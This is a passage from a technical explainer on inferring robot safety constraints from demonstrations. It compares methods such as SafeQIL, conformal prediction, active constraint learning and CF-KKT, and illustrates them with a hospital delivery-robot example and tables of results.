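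UAICRL has no confidence level for the user to set. Xu and Liu write that it lacks a rigorous theoretical analysis, partly because it is hard to define the exact set of constraints that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues write that ICRL methods in general have few guarantees about how accurately they recover a constraint, and that the uncertainty-aware methods, including CA-ICRL, still need to try out policies during training.

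### Penalizing unfamiliar states

Instead of inferring a constraint, Papadopoulos and Vouros train a network to estimate the probability that a state comes from the demonstrations. Their method, SafeQIL, uses this probability to change the *value* of each action, which is the total future reward the robot expects from it. The robot learns from the ordinary task reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of the estimated probability, which is −0.7 for a probability of 50% and −4.6 for 1%.

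SafeQIL also caps the value of actions in unfamiliar states, where a robot could otherwise overestimate the reward. It finds the most similar demonstrated state and lowers the action's value if that value exceeds the value of the demonstrator's action there. (The printed formula selects the least similar state, but the text describes the most similar one.)

The penalty is the same whether the porters avoid the corridor because it is forbidden or because they seldom need it. SafeQIL has no nominal model to tell these cases apart, and no λ. Unlike a ban, the penalty is finite, so the robot can still enter an unfamiliar area if the alternatives are bad enough, and it learns to prefer actions that lead back to familiar areas. If the lift is broken, the robot may therefore enter the corridor, which helps if the corridor is only rarely used but breaks the rule if it is forbidden.

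The results on the four tasks with 40 human demonstrations were mixed. SAC, the standard algorithm that SafeQIL builds on, ran without any constraint:

| Task | Safety cost, SafeQIL | Safety cost, SAC | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, SAC | Reward, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation among obstacles | 34 | 49 | 5.3 | 27.5 | 11.4 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 29 | 392 | 27.1 | 58.8 | 24.3 |
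| Pressing buttons | 70 | 299 | −3.8 | 19.5 | 14.1 |
| Pushing an object | 57 | 245 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task, but the human demonstrators had no safety cost and earned more reward on three of the four. On the circling task, variational ICRL did better, with a cost of 5 and nearly the same reward as SafeQIL. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the penalty for unfamiliar states on the navigation task, the cost rose from 34 to 45. Removing the cap lowered the average cost slightly, but the cost varied much more between training runs.

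Papadopoulos and Vouros also repeated two of the tasks with 80, 160 and 320 demonstrations, and most methods tended to get worse, especially on a measure that penalizes unstable results. SafeQIL's cost on the pushing task went from 57 with 40 demonstrations to 100 with 160 and 77 with 320. Each setting had only three training runs, so some of this may be chance. They suspect that the demonstrator changed strategy between sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting examples. The demonstrations for CA-ICRL's robot tasks came from trained agents, whose strategies don't drift between sessions. A hospital that keeps collecting recordings until the reward is high enough can't assume that recordings of its porters will produce the same steady improvement.

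### Guarantees that hold at a finite sample size

Unlike CA-ICRL, *conformal prediction* comes with a proof that its stated probability is correct for a finite sample. If 25 past observations and one new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 26 ranks. It is therefore no larger than the 24th smallest past value with probability at least 24/26, or about 92%, whatever distribution the values come from.

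*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies this to robot safety. A person watches a robot's runs, possibly in simulation, and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The method treats as suspect every state within a distance r of a stopping point. It sets r by ranking the distances between each stopping point and its nearest neighbor. On average over possible samples, the suspect region contains at least 1 − ε of the states where the same robot would become unsafe. The guarantee holds even if the distance measure is poor, but the region may then be so large that it causes many false alarms.

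Feldman and colleagues used such regions to give warnings and to switch a quadcopter to a backup mode, which made its controller safer in tests that included 30 real flights. But once the robot changes its behavior, its errors may occur in new places that the original guarantee doesn't cover.

The number of observed errors limits how small ε can be. A finite r requires at least 1/ε − 1 of them, which is 9 for ε = 10% and 99 for ε = 1%. With no observed errors, as in the hospital's violation-free log, only a region that contains every state has the guarantee. Feldman and colleagues remark that if many runs produce no errors, the robot is presumably safe enough already. This makes sense when the runs are the robot's own, but a clean log from the porters is weak evidence of where a robot with a different policy would go.

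Other recent guarantees also require data beyond acceptable demonstrations. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses recorded spills to set the threshold at which a robot handling a bottle switches to a safe fallback. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) calibrates feasible and infeasible points separately, so each group has its own coverage guarantee. These two guarantees correspond to the distinction between false and missed constraints, but the calibration data must include both groups.

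*CompCPZ* (2026), which concerns robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, comes closest to the guarantee promised in CA-ICRL. It constructs an inner and an outer set, and proves that the whole true constraint set lies between them with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee therefore covers the full constraint rather than a single trajectory. However, its calibration data are scenes where the true constraint set is already known. By the paper's formula, estimating the coverage to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 such scenes. A hospital could use the method if it had the official rules of many similar buildings, but its porters' log alone would not be enough.

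Acceptable demonstrations are enough to guarantee a limit on the opposite error, in which the robot wrongly forbids something the porters do. Feldman and colleagues mention earlier work on anomaly detection that uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms. Suppose the hospital measures how far each of 99 new deliveries is from the nearest one in its existing log, and permits everything up to the 95th smallest of these distances. If the deliveries are exchangeable, a porter's next delivery falls within the permitted range with probability at least 95%. This doesn't limit missed constraints, because a forbidden route may run close to a permitted one.

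An assumption about the form of the rule can also provide a guarantee against missed constraints. For example, if the hospital knows beforehand that the permitted speeds through a door form a single range, the closure rule limits both errors without any observed violations.

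## Collecting data that make an absence informative

If porters use a permitted corridor in 1% of deliveries, the hospital needs 299 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing them use it at least once. That 1% depends on where the porters start, where they are going and which lifts are working, and the hospital can influence all of these. It can also ask a supervisor whether the corridor is open.

### Choosing deliveries that would use the corridor

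Suppose the hospital records deliveries to a ward beyond the kitchen that porters can reach equally quickly through the corridor or the main hallway. Under the maximum-entropy model, porters would choose the corridor half the time if it were permitted, so p rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The chance that five deliveries all avoid a permitted corridor is then 0.5^5, or about 3%, so five recordings are enough to bring this chance below 5%, instead of 299. Each delivery that avoids the corridor is also stronger evidence of a ban. With a prior probability of 10% for a ban, it takes 8 such deliveries to reach a posterior of 95%, compared with 512 when p was 0.01.

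This assumes that porters would use the corridor if they could. If they avoid it because it is cold, p stays low and five absences mean little. The hospital can check by recording the same porters at a similar passage that it knows is open. If they take that passage on only one trip in ten, 0.1 is a better estimate of p, and the hospital needs 29 deliveries. The deliveries should also come from different porters, because five runs by one person with a fixed habit provide little more evidence than one run.

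In the five-by-five grid that Chou and colleagues enumerated, some demonstrations were far more informative than others. Given the agent's preference for short routes, the first demonstration cut the 33.5 million candidate constraints to 11,648, the second to 48, the third to 12 and the fourth to 3. All four had the same agent and rule but different starts and goals.

Demonstrations can't reveal some parts of a constraint, whatever their starts and goals. Chou and colleagues prove that if an agent moves at most a distance Δx per time step, demonstrations can show only that the outermost layer of a forbidden region, Δx thick, is forbidden. Any shortcut that goes deeper also passes through this layer, so a ban on the layer alone would explain why the agent didn't take it. Knowing this layer is enough for a robot that always starts outside the region. But demonstrations may not reveal even the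 whole layer. If the agent minimizes distance, a path along a straight wall provides no evidence of the wall, because no shorter path exists.

### How an active learner picks its queries

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automate the choice of starts and goals. Their method, GP-ACL, describes the constraint by a function g that is positive at forbidden positions and negative at permitted ones, so the boundary is where g = 0. After an initial set of demonstrations, it repeats these steps:

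1. Find the points where a demonstration presses against the boundary. If a path bends where a straighter one would have cost less, something must have blocked the cheaper path. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions*, which a locally optimal path satisfies, turn this idea into a calculation. They also give the direction the boundary faces.
2. Fit a *Gaussian process* to these points. This is a probability distribution over functions. At every position it gives a best estimate of g and a variance, which is larger far from the data.
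3. Draw several functions at random from the distribution. Each one is a complete guess at the constraint.
4. On the boundary of each guess, find the point with the largest variance.
5. Choose a start and a goal for which the cheapest path would touch the boundary at that point if the guess were right.
6. Ask the demonstrator for these runs and add them to the data.

Suppose porters' paths have traced the west side of an area where staff keep oxygen cylinders, but not the east side. The guesses then have the same western edge but different eastern ones, so the method's next request is for a delivery that passes just to the east. The area is small if the porter cuts in close, and probably larger if the porter swings wide.

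Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. They then tested how many randomly sampled positions each version misclassified:

| Simulated system | Constraints | Errors with chosen queries | Errors with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| Point mass in a plane | 4 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Point mass in three dimensions | 1 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Quadcopter | 1 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

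Where there were several constraints, the figures are averages. In the unicycle tests, the two versions differed mainly near the edges of the obstacles, since both classified most of the interior correctly. The advantage was smallest on a rectangular obstacle, where the error fell only from 3.1% to 2.4%. Its straight sides may explain this, because a path along a straight side doesn't bend. For a robot arm with seven joints, Qiu and colleagues report fewer errors than with random queries. They give no percentage because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

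These percentages count false and missed constraints together. They also come from simulated demonstrators that suit the method well, because each one solved an optimization problem with a cost function and dynamics that the learner knew. A porter who walks around a wet patch or stops to let a visitor pass also bends the path, and the method could mistake that bend for a boundary.

The queries can be risky. The method requires a start or goal to be permitted under the sampled guess and to have at least a chosen probability of being permitted overall. The experiments set this threshold at 55%, or 30% for one type of start. A porter who knows the rule can refuse to start a delivery in a forbidden room, which would be useful information, but a demonstrator that doesn't know the rule can't.

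### Several tasks under one constraint

A hospital that can't arrange special deliveries may already have recordings of porters doing different jobs. The corridor may be a detour for porters carrying supplies to the wards but the direct route for those taking meals from the kitchen. If the same rule applies to both, one recorded meal delivery through the corridor shows that supply porters are allowed to use it too.

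Suppose 100 recordings cover ten jobs, with ten deliveries each. If the corridor is permitted, a delivery uses it with probability 0.01 in nine of the jobs and 0.5 in the tenth. The chance that all 100 deliveries avoid it is then 0.99^90 × 0.5^10, or about 0.04%. If all 100 deliveries came from one of the nine jobs, that chance would be 37%.

Kim and colleagues build a method on this idea. For each task, the method trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. It then adjusts the constraint to separate the runs of all these policies from the runs of all the experts, and repeats both steps. A place that seems forbidden in one task stays allowed if experts go there in another.

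The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, using ten tasks with different combinations of start and goal. The robot could pass through the walls, but each step inside one was penalized, and the method had to infer where the walls were. From a single task, it inferred false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then taking the average or maximum of the ten also failed. This makes sense because a single permitted visit should be enough to show that a passage is open, but nine constraints from tasks that never visit it can outweigh the one from the task that does. Training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the walls.

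The policies were tested on the same ten tasks, so the experiment provides little evidence about new ones. Kim and colleagues give two theoretical conditions for new tasks. To identify the constraint exactly, they require as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. No expert's behavior may be a mixture of the others', and each expert must be optimal and limited by the constraint. For a hospital with 50 zones and four directions of movement, that would take 200 such experts. They call these assumptions "quite strong".

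The weaker condition asks only for good results on average over tasks drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The number of tasks it needs is of the order of

ln(|F|/δ) · (2T)² / ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, T is the number of steps in a run, and ε is the allowed error in estimating how much more a policy violates a constraint than the expert does. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 5% and ε = T/10, this is about 4,000 tasks. The formula doesn't say how many demonstrations each task needs, because Kim and colleagues leave out the error from having finitely many. In practice, the hospital needs enough tasks to include one that uses the corridor, and enough recordings of that task to see it happen.

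Pooling reduces false constraints, but it also assumes that the rule is shared. If the corridor is open to meal trolleys but closed to supply trolleys, the pooled data will show it as open, and the supply robot will miss the constraint and break the rule.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) adapt the method to experts who follow a known controller and deviate from it only for safety. They note that the demonstrations must cover the safe states well. If an expert deviates for another reason, the learner can mark the safe states the expert skipped as forbidden.

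They also cite a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of multi-task inference recovers the forbidden states and every state from which the system can no longer be sure of avoiding them. For a trolley, this set might include being two meters from the corridor door and moving too fast to stop. The set is right for that trolley, but some of its states would be false constraints for a trolley with better brakes, which could enter them safely.

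### Labels and direct answers

No choice of tasks will show whether the corridor is banned if porters have no use for it, or dislike it so much that they would never take it, because the recordings would contain no corridor trips either way. The hospital can then ask someone who knows the rule, and a truthful answer will settle the question.

Gold showed in 1967 that every countable collection of candidates is identifiable in the limit from examples labeled as permitted or forbidden. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if the labeled examples are independent random draws, the best possible rate for any nontrivial collection is exactly e^(−n). This holds even for collections that fail Angluin's condition, for which no rate is possible from permitted examples alone.

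A simple learner shows why labels make such a difference. It goes through its list of candidates in order and names the first one that agrees with every label so far. Suppose the true candidate is number k on the list. Each of the k − 1 wrong candidates before it misclassifies at least one behavior, and the learner discards that candidate once the behavior appears with its label. If each of these behaviors has a probability of at least p, the union bound gives

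probability of a wrong answer ≤ (k − 1)(1 − p)^n.

With only permitted examples, this argument fails for a candidate that is too large, because no example ever contradicts it.

For example, suppose the candidates are those that forbid at most one behavior. If the list starts with "everything is permitted", the learner gives that answer until a behavior appears labeled as forbidden. That label leaves only the candidate that forbids that behavior.

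The constants still depend on the distribution, but p is now the probability that a labeled example concerns a given behavior. The theorem requires p to be above zero for every behavior, including the forbidden ones. Porters who obey the rules can't supply labeled examples of forbidden behaviors, but a supervisor can. The hospital would need to ask the supervisor about 149 routes drawn at random from a catalog of 50 to have a 95% chance of covering the corridor, but only one question if it asks about the corridor directly.

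Suppose supervisors give the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not the action is forbidden. The answer "forbidden" then multiplies the odds of a ban by 0.95/0.05 = 19, which raises a prior of 10% to a posterior of 68%. About 293 deliveries without a corridor trip would have the same effect if Φ = 1%, but only about four would be needed if Φ = 50%. Questions are therefore most valuable for actions that porters would rarely take even if allowed.

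Supervisors' answers can also provide evidence that recordings cannot. In an earlier example, a 10% chance that porters disliked the corridor so much that they would never use it kept the probability that it was forbidden below 53%, however long the log was. One answer of "forbidden" would raise 53% to about 95%. A second answer adds less if it comes from the same supervisor, who may repeat the same mistake.

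For a numerical limit, each question can halve the uncertainty. Suppose porters have driven through a door at up to 1.1 meters per second, the trolley's top speed is 2.0, and the permitted speeds form a single range. The hospital first asks whether 1.55 is allowed, then asks about the middle of whichever half still contains the limit. Seven truthful answers locate the limit to within 0.01 meters per second. With recordings alone, halving the closure rule's error takes about twice as many deliveries. The questions rely on the permitted speeds forming a single range, and would miss a banned band of speeds below 1.1.

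A supervisor's label is also less informative when it covers a whole delivery, because the robot doesn't know which step broke the rule. Chou and colleagues calculate the effect for a route through T grid cells with a permitted start and goal. Knowing that the route is forbidden excludes only the candidates in which all T − 2 cells in between are permitted. For a 12-cell route, that is one candidate in 1,024. If the route differs from a permitted one in a single cell, knowing that it is forbidden excludes half the candidates. A question about a delivery that enters both the loading bay and the corridor is therefore less useful than one about the bay alone. Answers can also be too broad. A supervisor who says that the corridor is open may be thinking only of the morning, before the cylinders arrive.

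Information other than labels can also help. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues that gives the learner *computational traces*, which record how a machine checks each permitted string. These traces make languages identifiable across the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of formal languages by how much computing machinery they require. In the hospital, a rough equivalent would be a porter who explains, step by step, why each route is allowed.

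### Counterfactual runs in place of violations

If nobody can answer questions and violations are too dangerous to record, a learner can generate its own examples of forbidden behavior. Zhang and colleagues do this with *Counterfactual KKT* (CF-KKT). The method takes a short stretch of a demonstration, 24 steps in the main experiments, and uses learned dynamics to simulate 64 variations with randomly altered actions. It scores each variation by adding its reward to an estimate of the reward still to come from the state where it ends. It then treats the variations that score higher than the demonstrator's own actions as examples of forbidden behavior.

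Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variation must break the constraint at some point, because otherwise the demonstrator would have used it. The proof assumes that the demonstrator chooses optimally and that the simulated dynamics and the estimate of later reward are exact.

None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the selected variations against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the variations broke the constraint at some point. In one task, where the robot must not go too far backward, no variations broke the constraint at the first step but 83% did at the last step, so very short simulations would have missed the violations.

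A network trained only on the variations rejected every state in the test data, so CF-KKT also trains on the demonstrations, using a simplified form of the KKT conditions. When trained only on the demonstrations in this way, the network permitted too much in four of the five tasks.

The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a second data set of possibly rule-breaking runs. The table gives violations per 1,000 steps, averaged over ten training runs, and the share of test data that the true and inferred constraints permit:

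| Robot and constraint | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT | Truly permitted | Permitted by CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 88 | 3 | 77% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 82 | 15 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 111 | 18 | 45% | 24% |
| Half-cheetah, position | 83 | 54 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170 | 74 | 26% | 20% |

CF-KKT reduced violations on every task and earned more reward on two of them, but it always permitted less than the true constraint did. For the hopper, the true constraint permitted 45% of the data, and CF-KKT must have wrongly forbidden at least 21 of those 45 percentage points, nearly half. The constraint learner used no unsafe data, but the policies in this comparison trained on the second data set after the inferred constraint had filtered it.

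In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas, defined as the area in both divided by the area in either. The overlap averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so the result measures how well each method ranks positions, not whether it would have drawn the boundary in the right place by itself.

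If the form of the rule is known and the demonstrator is optimal, one demonstration can be enough to infer the rule. For the half-cheetah, whose position must not fall below −3, a simpler version of the method put the limit at −2.98 after one demonstration. For an ant with the same rule, it put the limit at −2.05, wrongly forbidding positions between −3 and −2.05. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to a demonstration that fitted the optimality conditions less well.

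CF-KKT also requires a known reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reward with a neural network trained to predict its values, violations on the half-cheetah task rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. Violations fell to 51 when they also trained the network to match how the reward responds to small changes in state and action. Errors in either the reward or the learned dynamics can create false constraints. For example, if the demonstrations never cross a carpet, the simulation may overestimate how fast a trolley moves on it, making a slower route look like an improvement.

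The method provides little information about an action that wouldn't improve on what the demonstrator did, so the hospital would still need recordings from days when the lift is out of service.
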